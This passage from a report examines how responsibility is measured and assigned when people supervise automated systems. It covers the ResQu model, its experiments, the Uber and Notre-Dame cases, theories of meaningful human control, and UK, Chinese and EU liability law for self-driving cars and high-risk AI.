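An organisation can make a supervisor fully responsible for decisions she hardly affects. For example, a hospital could hold a doctor answerable for every diagnosis she signs, even if she signs whatever the software recommends. She would have full role responsibility but almost no causal responsibility. To measure the gap, the hospital would have to measure how much she contributes to the diagnoses.

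### The supervisor's share of the decisions

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a measure based on information theory, the mathematics of signals and uncertainty. They define a person's share of causal responsibility as

Resp(*Z*) = *H*(*Z* | *Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ*) / *H*(*Z*)

Here *Z* is the resulting action, and the *Y* terms are the measurements, analysis and selected action that the system contributed. *H* is entropy, which measures an outcome's uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has none. A toss of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, because the result is easier to guess.

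The numerator is the uncertainty about the action that remains once everything the system did is known. The model attributes all of this remaining uncertainty to the person. Dividing it by the total uncertainty gives the person's share, which is between 0 and 1.

For a system that only recommends one of two actions, the formula shortens to *H*(*X* | *Y*) / *H*(*X*), where *X* is the person's choice and *Y* is the advice. Suppose a program advises a doctor to treat half of her patients, and she departs from each kind of advice 10% of the time. She then also treats half of them, so *H*(*X*) is 1 bit. The uncertainty left in her choice once the advice is known, *H*(*X* | *Y*), is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. Her share of the responsibility is therefore about 0.47. It would be 0 if she always followed the advice and 1 if her choices had no relation to it.

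The doctor changed only 10% of the cases but has a share of 0.47, so the share doesn't measure the fraction of cases she decided. It is larger because entropy rises steeply with the first few departures from the advice. A doctor who departed from it 1% of the time would have a share of 0.08.

Douer and Meyer also calculated the share that a perfectly rational person would have, which depends mainly on how her ability compares with the system's. They measure ability as sensitivity, the distance between the average readings for the two kinds of case, in standard deviations. In their main example, her share falls below 20% when the system is more than twice as sensitive as she is, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. If the two are equally sensitive, her share is 40% to 60% when both are good and 60% to 80% when both are poor, because she gets little information from a poor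 system.

One example is a weapon that identifies targets by itself. In one version it fires only if the operator authorises it, and in the other it fires unless she aborts. The operator's share of the responsibility is the same in both, since she has the same information and the same final say, although many people consider the first much safer. The equal share assumes that she always responds in time. If she has fallen asleep, only the second weapon fires.

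### What people did, and what they felt they had done

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) tested the model on 60 students who played quality inspectors in a factory. Each student looked at a rectangle and decided whether it was an intact or defective item. Defective items were longer on average, but the lengths overlapped. A red or green light showed how a classification system had labeled the item. Students earned one point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting an intact item, and lost two for accepting a defective one.

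The lengths overlapped heavily for half of the students, which made them weak inspectors, while the other half had an easier task. Every student worked with both a weak system that classified 69% of items correctly and a strong one that classified 87% correctly. Afterwards they answered three questions, on a scale from 1 to 7, about how much they had contributed.

| Inspector and system | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
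|---|---|---|---|
| Strong inspector, weak system | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Weak inspector, weak system | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Strong inspector, strong system | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Weak inspector, strong system | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |

The model ranked the four combinations correctly, and the students' feelings of responsibility followed the same order. But students who were weak inspectors working with a strong system had nearly four times the share of influence they should have had. According to Douer and Meyer, these students overestimated their own ability compared with the system's. Their extra influence lowered sensitivity from 2.3 for the system alone to 2.0 for the students and system together, so they would have done better to obey the system's light.

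In a second experiment, 30 more students acted as weak inspectors and used a strong system with two settings. One setting suited the students' scoring rules. The other was extremely cautious and flagged 99.6% of defective items, but also 65% of intact ones, so a red light was right only about half the time. The predicted share rose from 12% with the first setting to 73% with the cautious one, and the measured share rose from 43% to 85%. With the cautious setting, the students were no better at telling defective items from intact ones than they would have been alone, although the system was more than twice as sensitive as they were.

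The same thing happens when a developer makes a detector more sensitive. Each alarm becomes weaker evidence of a real problem, so the supervisor has to rely more on her own judgment, which may be worse than the detector's.

Unlike many supervisors, the students learned after each decision whether it was right, and they had plenty of practice because 40% of the items were defective. Even so, their sense of responsibility depended more on how good the system seemed than on how much they had contributed. A supervisor who almost never learns the outcome has even less information for judging their own contribution.

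### The cheese factory

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the formula to a real job in an Israeli dairy. Sensors in 30 milk containers signal when a container is empty, and the control-room operator presses a button to flush it with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator flushes it, the dairy loses an average of 5,040 shekels in milk and detergent. He can climb up and check the container first, but if the alert was correct, the delay costs 750 shekels.

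The alerts are right 99.975% of the time. Operators estimated that 90% of the time they correctly remembered which containers were full. So even when an operator believes a container is full, an alert means there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. Flushing it has an expected loss of about 11 shekels, while checking it costs about 748. The best policy is to flush at every alert, and an operator who follows that policy has a share of zero, because the sensor determines everything he does.

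Five employees then judged an operator who had followed the policy and ruined 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator assigned him little responsibility, but the shift supervisor, the quality manager, the chief financial officer and a production worker blamed him for the loss. In another scenario, an operator distrusted a correct alert and went to look, and three of the five held him responsible for the delay. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal and compare them to the "fundamental attribution error", the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character instead of their circumstances. They write that the student experiments showed the same tendency, but the published account of those experiments reports that students rated another person's responsibility much like their own.

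The managers also had a better argument than this diagnosis suggests. The calculation gives the operator two choices, but the shift supervisor pointed out that the operator could also have called him. The supervisor had filled that container half an hour earlier, and a full container lasts about four hours. Given the dairy's costs, a check is worthwhile once the chance of a false alert exceeds about 13%, and the chance may well have been higher than that for an alert so soon after a refill. The operator's zero describes the average alert, so he may still have had reason to doubt this one.

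### Why a share is not a measure of fault

Douer and Meyer acknowledged that the ResQu share is an average and can't show who was responsible for a single past event. It also assumes stable behaviour, but Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on.

More seriously, the share doesn't depend on whether the person was right to depart from the advice. Suppose a program advises on 1,000 cases, half in each direction, and is wrong in 100 of them, spread evenly between the two. One supervisor overrides exactly the 100 wrong answers and leaves no errors. Another overrides 100 answers at random, which corrects about 10 errors and creates about 90 new ones, leaving about 180. Both have a share of 0.47. A supervisor who always agrees leaves 100 errors and has a share of 0. A supervisor who always does the opposite of what the program advises gets 900 cases wrong and also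 has a share of 0, because her choices can be predicted perfectly from the advice.

If a regulator required a minimum share as proof of meaningful oversight, a company could therefore meet it by having staff disagree at random. Douer and Meyer's theoretical share avoids this problem because it assumes a rational person who departs from the advice only when she has reason to. Anyone who uses the measured share should report the error rate with it.

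The share also doesn't reflect the stakes. A supervisor whose one intervention in 10,000 decisions prevented an explosion would have a share of about 0.15%. Most of the supervisors in this report are there to handle rare cases, so a low share is weak evidence that they are useless.

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two other measures, both for single events. The first estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person. It compares the probabilities she should have assigned, given everything she knew, with those she would have assigned from the system's information alone and from her own information alone. The second measures how reasonable her action was. An action scores 1 if it had the best expected result given what she knew, and lower the further it fell short of that.

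In the paper's worked example, a system flags an item as a signal, which on its own implies a 72% chance that the item is one. The person's own observation implies a 1% chance. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, so she rejects the item, but it turns out to be a signal. She supplied 79% of the information and her decision was fully reasonable, but the outcome was bad. An investigator who looked only at her influence would have blamed her for the 8% chance that she was wrong.

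The reasonableness score has two weaknesses. It uses exponentials of the payoffs, so it depends on the unit they are measured in. An action that falls short by 0.1 scores about 0.90, but the same action scores almost nothing if all the payoffs are multiplied by 100. Investigators would need to agree on a scale before they could compare cases. The score also takes the person's information as given. A driver who was at fault for reading her phone instead of watching the road would still count as reasonable for not braking, because as far as she knew, she had no reason to brake.

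Other measures are based on what people could have done. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) counts an agent as responsible if it could have prevented the outcome by using a different strategy. It then divides responsibility using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each participant adds to every possible group. In one example, an agent with a 0.8 chance of being able to stop bears more responsibility than one with a 0.4 chance. The dairy operator would bear some responsibility under this approach because he could have checked. Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object that existing methods, including those based on Shapley values, tend to overblame whoever contributed most. Their method accounts for what each party could be expected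 to know, so it would assign the operator less responsibility if nobody had told him about the refill.

### Whether anyone is responsible for what nobody could predict

We cannot determine who ought to answer for an outcome by measuring influence. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible. We normally hold people responsible for a machine because they know how it behaves and can control it. But a machine that keeps learning once in use may act in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

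The philosopher Sven Nyholm disagrees. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* describes his view that a car may do most of the driving, but people are responsible because they set its goals, start it and supervise it, and it acts under their authority. John Danaher, also a philosopher, identifies a narrower gap, in which people want to punish someone for a serious injury but a robot lacks the beliefs or intentions that would make it a fitting target.

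Much of the disagreement is about what a person must foresee to be responsible for a failure. A carmaker that knows its cameras fail in fog is responsible for a crash in fog, even if it couldn't predict that particular crash. Someone who releases a machine without knowing how it will behave can also be held responsible for taking that risk. A gap in responsibility remains when a developer tested carefully and set sensible limits, but the system failed in a way that no reasonable test would have revealed. The law can still make the developer pay without showing that anyone deserved blame.

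Nyholm's reply also works much better for some people than for others. The executive who decides where to deploy a system does set its goals, but a driver who gets less than a second's warning has no real chance to supervise it.

### Blame that lands on the nearest person

While Matthias feared that nobody would be responsible for a failure, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish feared that the wrong person would be held responsible. Her paper *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) is named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of a complex system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, protecting the technology and its makers, even when the operator had little control.

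Surveys give her some support. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants rated how responsible a driver, the car and its manufacturer were for a crash, and whether the driver could have taken control. They put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that automation had made the crash harder to avoid. *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* reports that when an AI system is supervised rather than fully autonomous, people assign more responsibility to the supervisor and less to the other parties connected with the system. If so, a company that adds a supervisor may reduce its own share of the blame whether or not the supervisor makes the system safer.

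But people don't always blame the human. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one study in which participants held an autonomous vehicle less responsible for an accident than a human driver, and another in which participants judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) cites similarly mixed results from medicine, farming and everyday work. Elish's pattern is a risk, but it may not occur in a particular case.

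The first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car, in March 2018, shows why it can be hard to compare a supervisor's responsibility with their influence. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) summarises the official investigation. Uber's test car detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before impact, then spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and other things. It was not programmed to recognise someone crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. It warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. Prosecutors later charged the driver but not Uber.

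The warning was useless, which fits Elish's account. But the driver, whose job was to watch the road, had been looking down for about six seconds, allegedly at her phone. The time between the car's first detection and the impact was about twice the average take-over time in Zhang and colleagues' review, so an attentive driver might have braked in time. She could be at fault and still be taking blame that belonged to Uber, which had expected her to hold her hands just above the wheel for as long as the car drove itself.

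### Control that doesn't depend on the operator

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for "meaningful human control", a phrase that many people had used in debates about weapons without defining it. The first, "tracking", requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that matter for those reasons. The second, "tracing", requires at least one person involved in designing or operating the system to understand what it can do and to recognise that others may justly hold them to account for its effects.

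Neither condition requires a person to operate the system. A car that always stopped safely in fog, because its engineers understood the danger and designed it to stop, could meet both with nobody at the wheel. Douer and Meyer instead assume that meaningful control requires the person interacting with the system to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. A person interacting with the driverless car would have none, so on their view her control would not be meaningful. Under both views, an operator has no meaningful control if she sits in a closed room and authorises a weapon whenever a light comes on, with no information of her own.

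The tracking and tracing conditions are better at detecting sham control than at grading real arrangements. Tracking doesn't settle whose reasons count when a carmaker wants a smooth ride and a pedestrian wants the car to brake early. Tracing can also fail in a large company, where one engineer understands the cameras, another wrote the warning software, and the manager who would answer for both understands neither. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that the idea must be quantified before anyone can apply it. Numbers would help engineers compare designs, but the ResQu share shows that a number can easily measure something other than control.

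### The cheapest way to prevent the harm

Economists of law would assign the cost of an accident to whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, a party lawyers call the least-cost avoider. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed this rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Making the least-cost avoider pay gives it a reason to prevent future accidents.

The dairy's 30 containers produce about 144 alerts a day. Having the operator check every one would cost about 108,000 shekels a day in delays and prevent a loss of about 5,000 shekels a month. A second sensor of a different kind, or a screen showing when each container was last filled, would be worth buying if it caught every false alert and cost less than about 60,000 shekels a year. Only the dairy can buy either one, so the rule would put the loss on the dairy.

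In practice, the answer depends on which costs people count. A developer may treat a driver's attention as free, which will always make the driver seem the cheapest safeguard. If an hour of watching the road cost each driver just £1 in effort and boredom, the invented fleet's 10 million hours a year would cost £10 million, which would buy a lot of radar. Often only the developer knows what a better sensor would cost, and it has a reason to quote a high figure.

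The rule also works less well when both sides need to take care. A developer who paid for every crash would have a strong reason to improve its detector, but its drivers would have less reason to watch the road. Someone who thinks blame should follow wrongdoing will also object that a careful developer might pay for a careless driver's crash. The rule is still reasonable despite that objection, but only as a way of assigning liability, since it was never meant to establish who behaved badly.

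### Stopping, choosing and taking part

Chiodo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of "human in the loop" arrangement, which these arguments tend to treat as one. They use a concept from the theory of computation called an oracle machine, a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with the answer. In their analysis, the person is the outside source, and a question counts as real only if different answers can lead to different results.

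In "trivial monitoring", the person answers no real questions and can only let the program finish or stop it. An example is a route planner that offers a single route to take or leave. In "endpoint action", the program does its work, the person answers one real question, and the program returns that answer as its result. A route planner that offers a choice between the fastest route and the most economical works this way. In "involved interaction", the person answers more than one real question, with no limit fixed in advance. With a route planner, the person would begin by saying "I want to visit my sibling" and then answer questions about dates and luggage, and the planner might end by suggesting the train.

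This classification describes what a person's answers could change, whereas the ResQu share measures how much the person's choices vary independently of the system. The two can differ widely. For example, the dairy operator makes a real choice at the end of the process, but his share is zero if he follows the best policy. An auditor who read only the design documents would overestimate the operator's influence, and one who looked only at the operator's record would miss his power to refuse.

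Chiodo and colleagues recommend at least endpoint action and, ideally, involved interaction where the stakes are high, because a person who takes part throughout can catch problems earlier. They acknowledge that involved interaction isn't always best. It would be impossible in the seconds before a crash, and a long series of questions can tire a reviewer as much as a long series of permission requests.

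They also claim that there is an unavoidable trade-off between explainability and responsibility. A person who takes part at every stage understands more of what the system is doing and can steer it better. But her answers and the system's questions influence each other, so it may be impossible to work out whose contribution caused a failure. If she only approves a finished result, her part is easy to identify, but she may have no idea how the system produced it.

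The trade-off is plausible as a tendency, but the mathematics doesn't prove it. More questions create more possible paths, which makes the result harder to predict. But Chiodo and colleagues equate predicting what will happen with explaining what did happen, and these are different tasks. The machine in their model is deterministic, so an investigator with a complete log could replay a failure exactly, change one human answer and see what the machine would have done next. The investigator couldn't learn from the log how the person would have answered the questions that followed. Good records therefore reduce the problem without removing it, and a deployer who wants both close involvement and clear attribution should keep them.

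### Setting duty, control and knowledge side by side

The theories disagree about blame, but most of them rely on the same facts: what a person was supposed to do, what she could have done, and what she knew or could have found out. Chiodo and colleagues cite the conditions for effective oversight set out by Sterz and colleagues (2024), which require a supervisor to understand the system and to have the power to intervene, self-control, and suitable intentions. The last two are harder to check in advance.

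The table applies the comparison to five people, including the employee who received the fire alarm at Notre-Dame cathedral in April 2019. The alarm system used no AI, but Chiodo and colleagues include it because it failed in a familiar way. The alarm message gave no location, and the guard the employee sent to look went to the wrong attic. More than half an hour passed before anyone called the fire brigade.

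| Person | Assigned duty | Available control | Available knowledge | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dairy operator | Flush empty containers but not full ones | Can check or call a colleague first | A very reliable alert and an imperfect memory of refills | The time of the last refill |
| Uber test driver | Watch the road and take over | Brakes and steering | The road ahead, if she looks; an alert 0.2 seconds before impact | A usable warning, and help to stay attentive |
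| Notre-Dame employee | Have the alarm checked | A telephone, and a guard six minutes from the attic | The word "fire" | The location |
| Reviewer of a coding agent | Refuse dangerous commands | Can refuse any command | The text of the command, but often not the code it will run | What the command will do |
| Family doctor using the retinal test | Choose a suitable patient | Can decline to use the test | The patient's history | Nothing, for this duty |

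A deployer can fill in such a table before it uses a system, with one row for each duty. If the control column is empty, the person assigned the duty can't carry it out, so the duty has to move to someone else or to the system. If knowledge is missing, whoever can supply it most easily should do so. At the dairy this means a screen, and at Notre-Dame it would have meant a longer message. Of the five cases, the retinal test best matches responsibility to influence because its maker kept the duty of reading the image, which the doctor couldn't perform.

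The knowledge column should include what a person could have learned by doing her job. Otherwise, anyone could escape a duty by looking away. The Uber driver could have seen the pedestrian if she had watched the road, so her not knowing is no excuse. Uber needs a row too. It had a duty to put a car on the road that was fit for testing, and it had complete control over the software. It could also have found out, before a driver had to, that the software couldn't recognise a person crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

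## Assigning legal duties to developers, deployers and users

A deployer can compare duty, control and knowledge for each job its staff do, but legislators have to write one set of rules for every car or every hospital, often before they have seen many failures. They have used two main designs. In British and Chinese road law, a company is responsible for the driving while the car legally counts as driving itself, and the driver is responsible the rest of the time. The EU's AI Act gives the developer and the deployer separate duties that apply at the same time, regardless of who or what is in control.

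Much of this law has not taken effect. The table shows the position in late November 2026.

| Law | What it settles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 | Who compensates people hurt by a car that is driving itself | In force, but no car on British roads yet qualifies |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Who has the driver's duties when a car drives itself | Passed; full regulations planned for late 2027 |
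| Revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law | The same, for Level 3 and above | Draft; first reading in August 2026 |
| Chinese Supreme People's Court opinion on AI disputes | How courts apply existing law | Issued on 7 September 2026 and already guiding courts |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | What developers and deployers must each do | Passed; duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
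| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | When manufacturers pay for harm from defects | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |

### Britain moves the driver's duties to a company

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody has to monitor the vehicle or the road in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 feature can't meet that definition, however well it drives, because a driver must monitor it.

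Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which would often be the carmaker or the company that wrote the software. According to a guide for fleet companies on Mondaq, which publishes law firms' articles, this entity is responsible for the claim that the vehicle can drive itself safely and legally within its authorised limits. In the terms used earlier, it is responsible for the driving and for the stated operating conditions.

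Some authorised vehicles will carry a "user-in-charge", a person who could take control but isn't driving. While the feature is engaged, she is not responsible for how the vehicle drives, so she commits no offence if it runs a red light. She must respond to a "transition demand", the legal form of a handover, by taking control within a set period. The Act requires this period to be long enough for her to prepare, and the vehicle must keep driving safely until it ends. If she doesn't respond, the vehicle must still cope safely, but she loses her protection from prosecution.

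Suppose the car enters fog and alerts the user-in-charge one second before it hits a lorry. She was still within the transition period, or should have been, so the duty to drive had not yet passed to her, and the company can't transfer responsibility by giving a warning too late for anyone to use. But the Act doesn't fix the period in seconds, so how well it protects her depends on the length regulators accept. Reviews of take-over experiments have suggested 7 to 10 seconds for a distracted driver.

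The user-in-charge can still be at fault for switching the feature on. Under the 2018 Act, the insurer owes her nothing for her own injuries if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car start driving itself when that wasn't appropriate. For example, she might lose her claim if she engaged the feature in fog that she knew it couldn't handle.

If nobody in the vehicle can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey, with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems. The operator may be a different company from the self-driving entity, and the Mondaq guide describes several cases in which their duties could overlap. For example, mud might cover a delivery van's sensor before it leaves the depot, or severe weather might take the van outside its authorised conditions.

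Either company could be at fault when a self-driving van gets into trouble in fog. If the operator sent the van out despite a forecast of dense fog, it made a poor decision about the journey. If the fog was unexpected and the van's cameras failed to recognise it, the self-driving entity's technology was at fault. If the operator also had a live weather feed that nobody was reading, a regulator could reasonably blame both. British haulage companies already need an "operator's licence", so a company that runs driverless lorries may have to satisfy both licensing systems.

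### Robotaxis with a safety driver

The British design works less well for vehicles that drive themselves under supervision. On 3 September 2026, Uber began offering rides in London in cars that run on software from the AI company Wayve, with a licensed safety driver behind the wheel. *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, discusses who would pay if one of these cars crashed.

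Under the 2018 Act, if an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must pay, and injured people don't have to prove that anyone was negligent. A vehicle counts as driving itself when nobody controls it and nobody needs to monitor it. Because a safety driver is there to monitor the car, Anthony Gold concludes that her role would appear to exclude this strict liability, although the answer depends on the car's operating mode and her duties, not just on whether someone is in the seat.

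An injured person would then have to show that the safety driver was negligent, that the car or its software was defective, or both. Suppose a robotaxi in fog hits a cyclist one second after its first alert. If the safety driver was looking at her phone, the cyclist has a good claim against her. If she was watching the road and had no time to brake, she probably wasn't negligent, and the cyclist has to prove a fault in software he has never seen. Adding a supervisor can therefore weaken the cyclist's position, because he could have claimed from the insurer without proving negligence or a defect if the same car had hit him while legally driving itself with no supervisor.

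The problem should shrink as vehicles gain authorisation under the 2024 Act, but it will remain for any service that keeps a safety driver. Companies decide when to apply for authorisation, and they have a reason to delay because calling a system supervised leaves the legal duties with the driver. The Act limits one abuse of this choice by making it an offence to market a vehicle in a way likely to confuse people about whether it can drive itself.

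### China's draft law for Level 3 and above

China's draft revision of its Road Traffic Safety Law follows a similar pattern. It defines an automated vehicle as one that performs the whole driving task within its designed operating conditions (Level 3 and above). The ordinary rules for drivers apply when the automated feature is off or the car has only driver assistance. The legislature took public comments until 26 September, according to MLex's *China seeks feedback on road-safety law revision covering autonomous vehicles* (2026).

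If a car breaks a traffic rule while its automated feature is active, the manufacturer or importer has to deal with the violation unless it can prove that the feature had nothing to do with it. This puts the burden of proof on the party that has the driving data. The rule doesn't cover compensation. For that, the draft requires insurance for automated vehicles, leaves the details to the government, and keeps the general rules on fault and defective products for whatever the insurance doesn't cover.

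The draft requires manufacturers and importers to ensure that nobody can activate the feature outside its operating conditions. They must also tell owners truthfully what those conditions are, train them to use the feature, and avoid advertising that contradicts the conditions. For example, a company could not lawfully claim that its feature worked in all weather if it was not designed for fog.

A block on activation would stop a driver from switching the feature on in fog, but it would not address fog that forms later in the journey. The draft's chapter on automated vehicles, which the unofficial *Page-Aligned Guide to Automated-Driving Provisions* summarises in English, has no equivalent of the British transition demand. Separate technical rules would fill part of this gap. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reports that the industry ministry has proposed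 requiring a Level 3 car to move out of the way of traffic and stop if its driver ignores a takeover request. That requirement would not settle whether a driver who had one second to respond was at fault.

### A defective car and a careless driver

Few Chinese drivers can use Level 3 features yet. The government approved the first two Level 3 models in December 2025, for use in designated parts of Beijing and Chongqing. But 70.5% of new cars sold in 2026 had Level 2 assistance, according to industry ministry figures cited in *当汽车越来越智能，谁为方向盘上的风险买单*, a discussion among lawyers on 法治网, the website of China's *Legal Daily*. People driving these Level 2 cars still have all of a driver's duties. If the assistance system runs a red light, the driver gets the fine and the penalty points, and current law provides no way to transfer either to the carmaker.

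A criminal case that the Supreme People's Court published as guidance in February 2026 shows how firmly the court applies this rule. A drunk man named Wang switched on his car's Level 2 system, used an illegal device to defeat its driver monitoring, and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car later stopped in the road and blocked traffic. The court held that he was still the driver, sentenced him to a month and a half in detention, and fined him 4,000 yuan. Because Wang had deliberately disabled the monitoring, the case offers little guidance on how to treat a driver who was trying to supervise and couldn't.

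The court's opinion of 7 September deals with that problem more directly. If a defect in a car with driver assistance and a driver's fault together cause the same harm, the injured person can claim from the driver and from the manufacturer or seller in one case. 刘 (2026), a reporter for a Chinese business newspaper, suggests in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台* that this could stop carmakers from escaping responsibility because the system switched itself off a second before impact. That is a little optimistic, since the injured person still has to show that the late switch-off, or whatever led to it, was a defect.

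The opinion refers to Article 1172 of China's Civil Code, under which each party pays according to its share of responsibility, or equally if nobody can determine the shares. Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 million yuan, and a court assigns 60% to a driver who was dozing and 40% to a carmaker whose car failed to alert him. The driver owes 600,000 yuan and the carmaker 400,000. If the driver can't pay his share and his insurance doesn't cover it, the pedestrian can't recover it from the carmaker.

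Getting the evidence may be harder than calculating liability. The court's opinion allows judges to require carmakers, sellers and operators to provide complete and genuine driving records when these are needed to establish the cause of a crash, according to the state broadcaster 央视新闻's report *最高法明确智能驾驶汽车致损责任承担规则* (2026). Buyers can also sue a company that misled them about what its feature could do.

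Zhao, in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*, explains that the opinion is a policy document that guides courts in applying existing statutes, though it has considerable practical authority. It makes ordinary fault the default basis for liability when AI is involved in harm, unless a statute provides otherwise, as product liability law does for defects. Under the opinion, which Mondaq's *中国最高法发布《涉人工智能纠纷案件意见》* reproduces in part, judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system was, what its developer could have done to prevent the harm, and how far the user could foresee and control the harm. These factors are close to the control and knowledge columns in the previous section's table, so a user with no usable warning could reasonably argue that she wasn't at fault.

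### The EU gives each party standing duties

The EU's AI Act applies its main safety duties to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component of certain regulated products, and AI for listed purposes such as recruitment or deciding which emergency patients to treat first. The Act's term for the developer is "provider".

Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to state the system's operating conditions, including its intended purpose, the accuracy the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the input data the system needs and how well it performs for particular groups of people. Instructions for a sepsis model would be hard to defend under this rule if they gave an AUROC of 0.8 but omitted that the test cases included patients whose doctors already suspected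 sepsis. Article 13 is less useful for conditions that nobody foresaw.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, spot anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system safely.

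Of the six things a supervisor needs, this list covers understanding and authority well but doesn't mention time. A provider could still breach Article 14 by allowing too little time, because oversight that comes too late isn't effective. The list also includes remaining aware of automation bias, but the test-track crashes described earlier suggest that a warning alone may achieve little.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system, make sure that any input data it controls are suitable, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a serious risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. A hospital that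 bought a sepsis model and never checked how many cases it missed would have difficulty showing that it had monitored the model.

Under Article 25, a deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose in a way that makes that system high-risk. For example, a hospital that used a general-purpose language model to rank emergency patients by urgency would become the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to write the instructions and design the oversight for a model whose training it knows little about.

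The original developer must give such a hospital information and technical access, unless the developer has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough to remove that duty, although the Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models to document the models' capabilities and limits for companies that build on them. However, a hospital that tunes a sepsis model to its own patients can remain a deployer if the provider planned for the tuning in its original assessment.

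The Act leaves most vehicle safety to the EU's vehicle-approval law, so Articles 13, 14 and 26 don't apply to cars directly. Future vehicle rules must take account of the requirements on providers, including Articles 13 and 14, but need not take account of the deployer's duties in Article 26. The Act's definition of a deployer also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A taxi company can therefore be a deployer, but the Act places no standing duty of oversight on a private motorist or a patient who asks a chatbot about a rash, even though such users are the least likely to have training.

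The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, such as recruitment and emergency triage, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, a European hospital that wants good instructions from a developer has to rely on medical-device law or its own contract.

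### Defects, updates and proof

The AI Act regulates how companies behave, while the revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for injured people. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date, so most cars already on the road stay under the 1985 directive.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts must consider how the manufacturer presented the product, its instructions and its reasonably foreseeable use. If a carmaker advertises driving in all weather, people may therefore be entitled to expect more safety in fog. Foreseeable use can include some misuse, so a carmaker can't assume that every driver will watch the road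 for hours without a lapse.

The EU directive treats software itself as a product, while the Chinese court's opinion applies product liability to AI products in physical form. Both cover a car, but only the directive clearly covers a diagnostic program that a hospital uses over the internet.

Software also changes after sale, and the old directive was written mainly for goods that don't. It let a manufacturer escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The revised directive removes that defence if the defect comes from software, an update, or the lack of an update needed for safety, as long as the product is still within the manufacturer's control. The ability to send updates can count as control. A carmaker that learned in 2029 that its 2027 cars failed to detect low sun, and that could fix the fault remotely, would take a legal risk by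 doing nothing.

An improvement doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. Without this rule, a manufacturer might hesitate to release a safer version because doing so would imply that the old one was defective.

The rules on proof help claimants like the London cyclist, who can't see inside the software. A claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once the claimant has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose the evidence it holds, with limits to protect trade secrets. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

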